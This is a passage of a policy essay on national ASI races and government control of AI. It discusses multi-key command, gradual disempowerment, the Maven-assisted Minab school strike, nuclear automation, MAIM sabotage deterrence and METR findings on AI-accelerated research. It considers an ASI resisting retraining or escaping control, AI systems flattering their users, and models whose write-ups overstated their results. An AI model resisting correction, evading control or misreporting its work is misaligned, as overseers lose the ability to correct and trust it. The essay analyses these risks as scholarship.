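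### Why an obedient AI suits a tyrant

A government that fears losing control of its ASI will want to make it as obedient as possible. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that this may increase the danger of tyranny. A misaligned AGI might disempower everyone, but a dictator couldn't rely on it to carry out a long plan. An aligned AGI would be much more useful to him.

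They add that the danger depends on whose goals the AI shares. If it shares only the cabinet's, it gives no weight to the interests of anyone else and could harm them without limit. An AI that shares the goals of everyone whose interests matter morally would leave nobody out, so alignment doesn't by definition lead to tyranny. Alignment also comes in degrees. An AI might be aligned enough not to take over but not enough to help somebody else do so. Or a partly aligned AI might help a dictator with one catastrophic act and still be likely to seize power later.

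In practice, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect many alignment techniques to make misuse easier. For example, a developer can use reinforcement learning from people's ratings to teach a model to refuse to help with a massacre. But the method works whatever the raters prefer, and a small amount of further training can undo what the model learned. A government could also coerce the developers into retraining a model that started out with safe goals.

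Whether an ASI keeps supporting the people in charge when they change their minds depends on how it is aligned. Suppose that in January a cabinet trains an ASI to share its aims, which include holding an election in the autumn. In June the cabinet decides to cancel the election. If the ASI is only statically aligned, its goals matched the cabinet's in January but may no longer match them, and it might try to make sure the election takes place. If it is dynamically aligned, its goals change with the cabinet's, and it helps to cancel the election.

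A state that wants to be able to correct its ASI therefore has good reason to prefer dynamic alignment, despite the danger. Corrigibility has the same drawback, because people who can correct an AI's goals can also give it worse ones.

Because of this trade-off, a government can't prove an ASI safe for its citizens by showing that the ASI obeys the government. That doesn't mean anyone should build a misaligned ASI to keep it out of a dictator's hands. The trade-off isn't inevitable, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call it a matter for further research.

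### An AI that answers to the law or to several people

One response is to build an ASI that refuses some orders. Katzke and Futerman compare it to a soldier who refuses an illegal order, and say it would have to put moral or constitutional principles above its operators' instructions. This would restore some of the resistance that a country loses when it automates its army. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect that an AGI with the goal of resisting misuse would mostly succeed, because it would be so much more capable than the people trying to misuse it.

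But plotters who controlled the training could try to remove the principles first. The ASI would be safe from the plotters only if it also resisted retraining, and then a legitimate government couldn't correct its mistakes either. Besides, few customers want an assistant that constantly looks for reasons to refuse.

It can also be legally unclear who is in charge. Two candidates might both claim to have won a presidential election, each with a court ruling in his favour, and both order the ASI to secure the capital. An ASI that must obey the lawful president would have to decide which of them that is, and its decision would probably be final. The AI would then have chosen the country's president, even though nobody had misused it. An ASI bound by law would help most against plainly illegal orders, such as an order to arrest the Supreme Court, and much less against a leader who changed the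 law one step at a time.

Another possibility is to make the ASI answer to several authorities at once. *The Enlightened Absolutists*, an essay by the political scientist Andy Hall, draws on Polybius, who thought the Roman republic was stable because the consuls, the senate and the popular assemblies could each block the others. For an ASI, there might be five keys, held by the president, each of the two parties in Congress, the courts and an independent agency. Any dangerous order, and any attempt to change the ASI's goals, would require three of the five keys.

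Suppose each keyholder has a 10% chance of joining a plot. With a single keyholder, the plot has a 10% chance of getting control of the ASI. If it needs three of five keyholders, and each decides independently, the chance falls below 1%. But their decisions might not be independent. A president who appointed three of the keyholders, or could threaten them, would again have sole control.

An order to stop could follow a different rule, under which any one keyholder could switch the ASI off. A plotter would then have to win over or disable all five, and the state would lose little of its ability to correct the system. But a single frightened or corrupt official could also shut down the country's defences. In a race, a government might find that harder to accept than the risk of a coup.

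Sharing keys wouldn't help if someone had secretly built the ASI to ignore them, so it would be safer for a country to have several ASIs from different developers. A reader's comment on *By Strong Default* suggests they could police one another, for example by watching for attempts to manipulate the public. They would need to be roughly equal in ability, but an intelligence explosion might leave one far ahead. Publishing the parameters of powerful models would spread power more widely still, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that it would also give many more people the chance to misuse the models.

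They are more hopeful about social measures, such as slowing the race, requiring outside experts to assess models before companies deploy them, and making developers liable for harm. These measures can reduce the risks of takeover and misuse together. But many of them take time, and so does persuading a president, a legislature and several companies to share command of an ASI. A leader who already had sole command would have little reason to share it, so the country would need to agree on the arrangement before the ASI was finished.

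## The view that governments hand over control a little at a time

A government could lose control of its country gradually, without a coup or a rebellious AI. Officials might let AI systems draft laws, set budgets and choose military targets because the systems did each job faster or better than people, until no official was deciding anything important. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* that steady improvements in AI could be enough to cause this, without a sudden breakthrough. People influence the economy, culture and the state partly by doing the work in them, so they could lose that influence as AI takes over the work.

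Citizens could lose influence over their government, or the government's leaders could lose influence over what the country does. The first could happen without the second, since a state that no longer listened to its citizens might still have full control of its ASI. The argument that citizens would lose influence seems much stronger than the argument that leaders would too.

### Why states answer to their people

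States answer to their people because of elections and courts, but also because they need people to pay taxes, staff ministries and fight wars. A government that treats its people badly enough may face strikes, desertion or emigration. Britain gave the vote to nearly all adult men and many women in 1918, near the end of a war that had required millions of soldiers and factory workers.

AI weakens governments' need for their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state funded by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to make sure its citizens are represented. Suppose five AI companies pay 90% of a government's revenue in equal shares. A general strike by everyone else would cost the government at most 10% of its revenue, but it would lose 18% if one company moved abroad. Even honest ministers would have reason to listen to the company first. If AI systems also did the work of the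 police and the army, voters would have very little to bargain with when a government ignored them.

Oil money has helped some governments rule without much tax or consent from their citizens. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has stayed one, so a state can become less dependent on its citizens' taxes and still answer to them. Norway does still need its citizens to run its hospitals, ministries and army, though, and a state with a superintelligent AI might not need people for that work.

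Kulveit and colleagues also expect politicians to rely on AI for advice about which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. Parliament would go on voting, but its members might understand less and less of what they were voting for.

### How the economy, culture and the state push one another along

Companies that profit from AI can spend the money on influencing policy and public opinion, which helps them make more. For example, a haulage company might replace its drivers with AI, then lobby for cheap electricity and looser rules. The government would agree because it had come to depend on the company's taxes. The former drivers would spend more of their day with AI companions and AI-written news, and gradually come to see automation as normal or even admirable. They would vote for politicians who promised more of it, and other companies would replace their workers too.

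Until now, a society whose ideas left its people unable to work or fight would lose out to its neighbours, which limited the spread of some harmful ideas. If machines did the work and the fighting, those ideas could spread without that limit.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes on the argument, accepts the point about culture but not the economic argument. People would lose their wages, but some would still own the companies and machines and receive the income from them. Even if AI systems somehow earned wages, governments could tax those wages at more than 50%. The owners would also remain the customers, and could refuse to pay for a culture that harmed them. On this account, wealth and power would end up with a small number of shareholders, executives and officials, much as in a coup, but without anyone having planned it.

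The notes also raise the question of how the leaders themselves would lose control. If engineers had solved alignment, a president could ask a truthful superintelligent assistant whether the country was heading for disaster. Only a few dozen people run the leading governments and AI companies, so they could probably agree to stop. The notes include an estimate that everyone losing power despite successful alignment is roughly a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. The estimate is a guess by someone who had spent a couple of days on the subject, but the question of how leaders would lose control is a good one.

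One answer is that the AI might be only partly aligned. The same notes describe a scenario with about twenty leading AI companies in several rival blocs. None of their systems aims to seize power, but customers prefer the ones that flatter them and play down distant risks. People who insist on truthful AI become a shrinking minority, and their warnings annoy everyone else. A president in that world could still ask for the truth, but she might prefer the flattering AI that usually advises her.

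### Why each step looks sensible

The other answer is competition. Suppose a military command lets an AI system find enemy missile launchers, and an officer spends ten minutes checking each one before a strike. The check prevents a mistake in one strike in a hundred. Then the enemy starts moving its launchers every eight minutes, so every checked strike arrives too late. The commander drops the check for launchers, and may well be right to do so.

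A year later the enemy's radar trucks also move faster, and the commander makes another exception. Since the system has a good record, the command cuts the number of officers who check strikes, and the ones who know how to find a launcher without the system retire. Nobody ever meets to consider whether the country should stop reviewing its strikes. Each decision concerns one kind of target, and each time, waiting for a person seems more dangerous than letting the system act.

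A ministry of finance or an intelligence agency could gradually hand control to AI. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that regulation would prevent this for long when countries, companies and individuals all gain by using the better system. He thinks preventing the handover would take more coordination, and more intrusive rules, than not building such systems in the first place.

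That argument may overstate how hard it is to stop the handover. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that governments can regulate companies, that few states lead in AI, and that those states will deal with each other repeatedly. In a repeated game, each side can hold back now because it expects the other to do the same in return. But this only works if each side can see what the other is doing, and inspectors would find it very hard to tell whether a foreign officer reads the file before pressing a button.

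### Deciding and approving

Officials often answer worries about military AI by promising that a person will make the final decision. The value of that promise depends on whether the person decides or only approves what the machine recommends. To decide, she must realistically be able to reach a different answer from the machine's, which takes time, some information that doesn't come from the machine, enough knowledge to judge it, and the freedom to say no without ruining her career. Without these, the machine has in effect made the choice, even if she approved it and the law may hold her responsible.

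In September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system showed five American missiles approaching. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm, partly because ground radar showed nothing and partly because he thought a real attack would be much bigger. An officer with only the satellite screen and thirty seconds to decide could have done little but accept the warning.

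### Maven and the school at Minab

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 is the clearest recent test of this distinction. American forces used the Maven Smart System, a program by the software company Palantir that combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence. Senior officials said that it identified the most important targets and helped choose the weapons (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). Officers can plan a strike on one screen in minutes, which used to take hours or days.

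*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the attackers hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds, and 13,000 within a month. That rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since planners had chosen many targets in advance and reviewers can work in parallel. Fifty officers, each working a twelve-hour shift on the first day, could have spent about 36 minutes on each target. But Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the time operators have to review a target is "exceedingly small".

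That first day, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, the vast majority of them children. According to Just Security, a preliminary US military inquiry reportedly found that US forces were probably responsible and had relied on outdated target coding by the Defense Intelligence Agency. The Pentagon still hadn't released its findings by 26 November.

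People disagree about how much AI had to do with the deadly strike on a school in Iran. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign who blamed human analysts. The neighbouring Revolutionary Guard compound was a fixed site, probably on a list the military had built up over decades, whereas AI mostly helped to find unknown or moving targets. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance for the school, and even an internet search might have revealed that the school was there.

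Six months later, a Bloomberg investigation suggested the opposite. Officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review described a series of preventable failures, including overreliance on AI, according to Torpey's *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (2026). Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general, had no part in the inquiry. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that Anthropic's model Claude worked with Maven during the war but did not directly create targets.

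These accounts could be compatible. An analyst could have labelled the site wrongly years before, Maven could have recommended it because of that label, and an officer could have approved the recommendation. Investigators also found that another analyst had noticed changes at the site and written a note, but nobody followed up on it because the military's systems didn't share information, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

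Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform had repeatedly prompted officials to recheck old intelligence, and that officials skipped this for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If so, people had the chance to decide and gave it up to save time, so the software was not solely to blame. A person probably did have the final say over the strike, but it is much harder to find anyone who considered that week whether the building was a military target.

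This kind of failure can happen without AI. In 1988 the overwhelmed crew of an American warship, the USS Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. With Maven, officers can plan strikes in minutes, so they will have many more to approve.

The war as a whole also went badly. In July, the American commander told Washington that his forces had mostly exhausted their list of targets, according to sources cited by Axios, but Iran was still fighting in late November. Feldstein thinks leaders confused the speed and number of strikes with victory. If control means setting goals and achieving them, the United States had rather poor control over the war, even though it had good control over where its missiles went.

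### Nuclear launch

A race could also tempt states to automate nuclear decisions, because faster weapons leave leaders less time to think. Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand" as a precedent. The Soviet Union built this system, officially called Perimeter, in the 1980s in case an American attack killed its leaders. Once officers had switched it on during a crisis, it would allow the surviving missiles to be launched if it detected signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and couldn't reach the high command.

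By most accounts, the designers considered full automation but rejected it, leaving the last step to a few officers in a deep bunker. It is unclear whether those officers would have made the decision themselves or only approved the system's. They would have known almost nothing except what the system showed them, and their orders were written for that situation.

The dead hand may also have made a mistaken war less likely. Soviet leaders who trusted it had less reason to launch at the first warning, because retaliation would follow even if they waited and were killed. Automating one decision, such as whether to retaliate, can therefore give people more time to make another, such as whether to believe a warning.

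Several nuclear states have since promised to keep people in charge. In 2022 Britain, France and the United States committed to keeping humans in control of and involved in all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should control the decision itself. Both governments again mentioned human control over AI after their leaders met in November 2026.

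A president might be the only person who can order a launch, but if everything she knows about the incoming attack comes from one AI system, she may just be approving its conclusion. The 2024 wording would permit that, but the 2022 wording arguably wouldn't, because it includes the word "informing". Neither promise provides for inspections. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep to such a limit, and think automation might appeal most to weaker states that are falling behind. They also warn that an AI short of superintelligence might miss things people grasp intuitively, and that an enemy might manipulate it.

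### Whether the handover is permanent, or even bad

Governments sometimes take decisions back from machines. Dutch authorities abandoned a system that had wrongly flagged families for welfare fraud, and the cabinet resigned over the scandal in 2021. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that a slow problem, unlike a coup or a sudden AI takeover, leaves time to understand it and respond with AI's help, so most of the work can wait until the problem appears.

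This is reassuring about the early stages. The Dutch families had courts, journalists and members of parliament on their side, and civil servants could do the work without the system. Reversing course is harder once the experienced staff have left and a rival is still using its own systems. It is harder still if the people who most want the reversal can no longer threaten the government with a strike or a lost election.

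On the other hand, AI development might not survive a long decline of the institutions around it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose power. If AI damaged the economy and the state badly enough, it might also disrupt the supply of chips, electricity and money that its developers need.

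A sceptic could add that no president has ever understood everything the civil service does. Chin and colleagues agree that people were losing control to varying degrees long before advanced AI. But civil servants pay taxes and use the hospitals they administer, so they share the public's interests to some extent even when nobody supervises them. A government that replaced them with an ASI would have to rely on alignment to make it share those interests.

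AI might also give people more control. The Decoder reports that some experts think more automatic cross-checking would have reduced errors like the one at Minab. Larry Lewis, who has advised the Pentagon on preventing civilian deaths, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for AI tools with features for preventing civilian harm, and so don't get them. A government can fix this by asking for those features when it buys AI tools.

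*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* goes further and argues that refusing to hand decisions to a well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake, much like letting a ten-year-old make them. People are often selfish and incompetent, and a better decision-maker might get them more of what they want. But of the four requirements for control, handing over decisions improves the government's ability to reach its goals and may weaken its ability to change them. It looks much safer if the government can take the decisions back later, just as a ten-year-old can take over decisions after growing up.

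### Telling useful delegation from lost control

The share of an AI's recommendations that officials approve is a poor measure of whether they are still making the decisions. Suppose an AI system recommends 1,000 strikes, of which 20 are mistakes. A careful reviewer rejects 18 of the mistakes and 2 sound recommendations. A careless reviewer rejects 20 at random and on average catches fewer than one mistake. Both approve 98%, so an inspector who saw only that figure couldn't tell them apart. A military could test whether its reviewers are making the decisions by secretly planting false targets among the real ones and checking whether the reviewers catch most of them at wartime speed.

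Lewis thinks that checking the results of a decision matters more than whether a person or a machine made it. A government that investigates its strikes, publishes what it finds and changes its procedures is still correcting its systems, even if they work very fast. By that standard, the unreleased findings on Minab are a bad sign, though the Pentagon may have made changes in private.

A ministry could also switch its AI off for a week each year to see what stops working. If officials can still do the work, even slowly and at greater expense, the government has delegated work it could take back. But if they can't pay pensions or track aircraft at all, the government's legal right to switch the system off gives it little practical control.

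Elections provide a rough test of whether leaders still control a whole country. A party might win after promising to tax AI companies heavily or to put people back in charge of the courts, then find that it can do neither. Governments break promises for many other reasons, so one failure would prove little. If several governments in a row had opposite programmes but got the same results, that would be much stronger evidence that the country's leaders had lost control.

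## Whether being first brings decisive power, and whether such power can be controlled

The case for racing to ASI assumes that the first state to build it could dominate every rival. Katzke and Futerman argue that for this to happen, ASI would have to increase the state's military power in one very rapid leap and overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrents.

The leap has to be rapid to be decisive, because military advantage is relative. Suppose AI makes American forces 30% more effective each year and China follows a year behind. The United States stays 30% ahead, which might decide a war over an island but wouldn't let it dictate terms to Beijing. If one year's progress made American forces fifty times as effective, the same one-year lead would be overwhelming. Slow progress also gives the trailing state time to copy the leader, or to foresee the outcome and interfere.

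Technologies that affect a whole economy tend to spread before one country can gain a large lead. Katzke and Futerman cite research by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe on general-purpose technologies such as electricity. The research suggests that a state can stay competitive without having the most advanced technology. If AI resembles electricity, the country that adopts it most widely may gain more than the country that trains the best model. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission has a similar worry, that China could gain an advantage by using AI widely in its factories.

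A state also can't dominate a rival that can still destroy its cities. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) therefore distinguishes "subnuclear dominance" from a "strategic monopoly". A state with a cyberweapon that could wreck a country's infrastructure would have subnuclear dominance. It could coerce other states but would still have to fear their missiles. A strategic monopoly would leave rivals with no way to retaliate. It might come from sensors that exposed every missile submarine, or from a near-perfect missile defence. The argument for racing depends on gaining a strategic monopoly, but much of what people say about AI and warfare supports only the prospect of subnuclear dominance.

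### Whether nuclear deterrence would survive

James Fearon doubts that superintelligent AI would provide a strategic monopoly. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that a nuclear-armed state has many possible countermeasures, even if it has no advanced AI. To escape retaliation, an attacker would have to destroy its enemy's nuclear weapons in a first strike or intercept nearly all of them in flight.

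An attacker launching a first strike has to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried warheads, and hit them at almost the same moment. If a country has hidden 200 weapons and the attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying them all is about 13%. Even at 99.9%, the chance that at least one survives is nearly one in five. Nobody could rehearse such a strike under real conditions, so Fearon can't see how even a superintelligent adviser could reliably estimate its chances of success. The defender can lower those chances by using decoys or choosing hiding places at random. Fearon passes on a colleague's suggestion that if submarines became easy to find in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could keep missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai.

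Missile defence has similar problems. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, and a bomb doesn't have to arrive by missile. A country that lost confidence in its missiles could smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's cities in advance, much as traffickers smuggle drugs. Russia is already working on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it is worried about American missile defences.

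As long as a rival could still land some nuclear weapons, economic and conventional military superiority gives a state much less leverage than advocates of racing expect. North Korea has a tiny economy and 7% of the population of the United States, yet the United States has been unable to make it give up its nuclear weapons. Fearon compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction rather than a wrestling match. The weaker side can still bid by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and it may win because it cares more about the outcome.

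Fearon admits that he would have no answer if ASI could brainwash enemy commanders. But he compares unlimited speculation about its abilities to Calvinball, a comic-strip game in which the players make up the rules as they go. Rendall and colleagues reply that people who debate whether ASI could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. This comparison is a good reason to doubt any confident prediction, including one of victory. Fearon adds that if ASI had godlike powers, racing for it would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with it.

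However, countermeasures such as building decoys and cutting nuclear command systems off from outside networks take time. A state that has already taken them is in a good position, but one that starts only after its rival's breakthrough may be too late if the leap takes only months. Fearon is probably right that being first wouldn't bring decisive power over a well-prepared nuclear state, but he could be wrong if the intelligence explosion is fast enough.

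His argument is also about states, and he says he has no considered view on AI systems that act for themselves. Deterrence works because governments want to protect their cities. An ASI that had escaped control might not care about any city, so nuclear missiles might not deter it. A state could therefore win the race, gain no decisive advantage over China, and still be unable to control the ASI it had built.

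### Theft and attack

A rival that is losing the race could erase the lead by stealing the leader's work. If it can't, it has more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman think the leader would struggle to avoid both dangers. The Soviet Union obtained important information even from the Manhattan Project. The leader could isolate its computers and closely monitor its staff, but good researchers might refuse to work in those conditions. Extreme security would also tend to concentrate the project in a few places, making it easier to destroy in a single attack.

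A rival would have to attack before the ASI existed, because by assumption a later attack would be hopeless. Katzke and Futerman expect that the rival might launch a limited attack on data centres or chip factories, with cyberweapons, conventional weapons or perhaps even small nuclear ones, and hope that Washington wouldn't respond with an all-out nuclear war. In one war game they cite, the states that were behind regularly resorted to direct military conflict. But real governments may not take ASI as seriously as the players in a war game about it do.

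Katzke and Futerman describe three situations in which a state could race without a serious risk of war, and find a problem with each. If its rivals hadn't realised what ASI would mean, they wouldn't attack, but they wouldn't be racing either. If the state could hide its progress, rivals wouldn't know when to strike, but huge data centres and their electricity supply are hard to hide. If rivals thought they could still win, they might hold back, but the race would then have to be too close for the leader to slow down for safety.

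Karl Mueller argues in another chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues that a rival might attack even if Fearon is right about deterrence, because its leaders could believe he is wrong. A government that fears a disarming strike may act on that fear even if such a strike is technically impossible.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI, want to use the threat of sabotage to create stability. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If any state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, so a state that expected this would have little reason to try. The rivals would have reason to act whether or not the leader could control its ASI, because an ASI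 under the leader's control would threaten them and an uncontrolled one would threaten everyone.

The sabotage would escalate in stages. A rival would begin by spying on the developer's messages and its employees' phones. It could then steal the model or secretly spoil its training, for example by corrupting the data or making chips fail more often. Training runs are unpredictable, so the developer might blame bad luck. If secret methods failed, the rival could openly attack the cooling or power supply with cyberweapons, then bomb the data centre, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Burying a data centre would offer some protection from missiles, but not from hackers or disloyal employees. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that it would also make construction take three to five times as long and raise total spending to several hundred billion dollars.

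Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers are already close to this situation, but would have to work to keep it stable. They say governments should tell one another which actions they would respond to and how, and build data centres far from cities. Governments should also accept inspections, so that nobody attacks a site that only runs chatbots. An AI inspector might one day examine a developer's code and report only whether the site was following the rules, without revealing any secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect the standoff to last for decades, but hope it will postpone superintelligence while states develop better ways of checking on each other.

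Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, calls deterrence by threat of sabotage "highly not crazy" if its assumptions hold, but doubts several of them. For it to work, every government would have to believe that its rivals took superintelligence seriously, would act to stop it, and would either succeed or escalate to total war. North Korea correctly bet that nobody would go far enough to stop its nuclear programme, and the threshold of superintelligence is much harder to define than a nuclear bomb. Mowshowitz also questions how much sabotage would achieve. Developers keep backups, their AI systems will do more and more of the error checking, and a delay of a few months might not matter much. Bombing many data centres would probably lead to full-scale war.

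Fast progress would make these problems worse. A data centre might look the same from outside the day before an intelligence explosion as the day after. If the explosion took only weeks, a rival that waited for clear evidence could be too late to stop it, and one that acted early might bomb a country over a false alarm.

MAIM would weaken the case for racing even if it worked imperfectly, since even a moderate chance of sabotage makes a national project a worse investment. If it did work, no state would have an ASI, so none could lose control of one, at least for a while.

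### How decisive power could lead to loss of control

If nobody stops the leader and Fearon is wrong, the first ASI will provide a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman argue that the state would then be more likely to lose control of its ASI, and that the consequences of losing control would be worse.

Being first would bring decisive power only if the ASI, on the day it was finished, was stronger than every army, every other advanced AI system, and any coalition of them that might form against it. If progress were gradual, other developers' systems would be only slightly behind. Progress around that time would therefore have to be extremely fast, perhaps because AI systems had taken over the research. Engineers would then have very little time to develop ways of controlling the system, and methods that worked on one generation might fail on another that was many times more capable. A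 race would also draw people and computers away from that work. If control failed, the state would face a system that could, by assumption, defeat any army, including its own.

Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a developer running 10,000 copies of an AI that does research at 100 times human speed. Even if overall progress became only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would take a year. In the three months a safety test might take, AI could advance as much as it previously did in two and a half years. They expect that a developer who ran this process at full speed would most likely lose control of it, because nobody could safely rehearse the later stages.

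Katzke and Futerman are more careful at first. They say they take no position on how likely loss of control is, and claim only that it is much more likely if ASI brings a decisive advantage than if it doesn't. Yet they conclude that the probability would be high, which doesn't follow. If gradual progress carried a 1% risk of losing control and very fast progress a 5% risk, their comparison would be correct, and a frightened government might still accept the risk. They would need separate evidence about how hard control is to show that a state would probably lose it. Their argument does rule out assuming a very powerful ASI when counting the benefits of winning and a much weaker one when counting the dangers.

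The claim that an ASI able to defeat armies could also defeat its owner assumes that the ASI does the fighting. Suppose it only designs a sensor that can find submarines, and naval officers build and operate the sensor. The country would gain a great deal of power, but the officers would control the sensor, and the ASI couldn't use it against them unless it had hidden something in the design. Katzke and Futerman reply that the ability to act autonomously is a key part of ASI's military potential. A state in a hurry probably would want to use that ability, but one that limited its ASI to design work and checked the designs would have a better chance of staying in control.

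### A slower route to dominance

The argument also depends on fast progress. In a footnote, Katzke and Futerman consider whether a state could instead pull ahead slowly. They think this is less likely because the losing states would foresee the result and intervene with espionage or force, and because gradual gains would spread across borders.

Both reasons have weaknesses. Britain industrialised gradually over several decades, then easily defeated China in the First Opium War of 1839–42. Its technology spread, and Germany and the United States caught up, but China didn't for a very long time. A country that can't get the most advanced chips might fall behind in a similar way. As for force, Mowshowitz points out that states have rarely launched preventive strikes, even when it would have made strategic sense. States may find a slow decline especially easy to tolerate, since there is never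 an obvious time to attack. But Qing China had no nuclear weapons, and Fearon's countermeasures work best when the defender has years to prepare them.

A state that became dominant over twenty years could test each generation of AI before it built the next, so it would be less likely to lose control. If it did lose control, the damage could be just as great. But this state would owe its position to chips, factories and widespread adoption, and would not have needed to rush. The slower route is therefore a reason to stay ahead of China in industry and computing, and barely supports rushing to build ASI.

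### Whether the leader could pause

Aschenbrenner argues that a leader can address the shortage of time by stopping partway and using some of its lead to work on safety. Suppose the United States enters an intelligence explosion six months before China, and each country's progress becomes ten times faster once its own explosion begins. The Americans stop after three months, having made progress that would previously have taken thirty. China starts its explosion three months later and takes another three to catch up, so the Americans can pause for six months, the length of their original lead.

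In this example, the pause is still six months when progress is faster, but the engineers have to use it to understand a system thirty months more advanced than the last one they knew well. If they want to keep part of the lead, they have even less time.

The danger of attack makes a pause harder. A lead long enough for a useful pause also gives the rival time to see that it is losing. During the pause, the leader has the most valuable AI system in the world, but that system can't yet protect the leader, so the rival has several months to steal or destroy the system. The pause works best if the rival is unaware of what is happening or too weak to act.

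The leader also has to notice that the explosion has begun. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's August 2026 assessment of the risks of automating its own research. METR agreed that the danger of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own early-warning threshold by then. If specialists with access to confidential data can disagree about this months later, a president may not know when to order a pause.

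### How fast AI is speeding up AI research

METR staff also measured the acceleration by studying Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and interviewing about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. They were confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change, and tentatively estimated that help from AI accounted for about 80% of it.

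The figure is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when one includes other companies' models. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers.

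Still, the finding is strong evidence that AI is already helping to build better AI. It doesn't establish that an intelligence explosion has begun, because a single doubling in speed might not be followed by more. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, consider what determines whether more doublings follow. Their key quantity, r, is the number of times AI software doubles in quality when the total amount of research doubles.

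Suppose AI systems do all the research and take a year to double the total amount ever done. The next doubling requires twice as much work. If r is 2, the first doubling has made the systems four times as productive, so the next takes six months and the one after that three. If r is 0.5, they are only about 1.4 times as productive, so the next doubling takes around 17 months. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1, even though AI does all the research. A shortage of computing power for experiments, or the time it takes to train each new model, could also slow it down.

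METR's estimate doesn't show what r is. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, which makes an explosion somewhat more plausible. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the acceleration kept compounding. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, calls this a naive extrapolation, and it depends almost entirely on that assumption. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which the company reaches when it observes or expects progress at twice the earlier rate and can plausibly attribute it to AI. Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed this threshold. On 10 November the company said that it had, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

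METR's other measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. On 20 November 2026, METR reported that time horizons on its tasks, which mostly involve software, were doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours for the best public models. At that rate, the longest horizons would grow tenfold in a year, to nearly seven working weeks. But a model that fails half the time still needs somebody to catch its failures, and skill at software may not carry over to other work.

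*Have AI capabilities accelerated*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds the same limit in other data. It found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in those subjects automatically, which makes it much easier to train models on them. Progress may not have sped up as much where answers are hard to check. A plan for a disarming nuclear strike is extremely hard to check, because nobody can try the strike twice. So AI might become superhuman at software well before anyone could trust its advice on whether such a strike would work.

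There is also evidence that AI can't yet do AI research by itself. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch experiment in which AI models had to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. In the human technique, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The AI models used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time to run experiments, but the best, GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved only 15% of the human technique's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups overstated their results.

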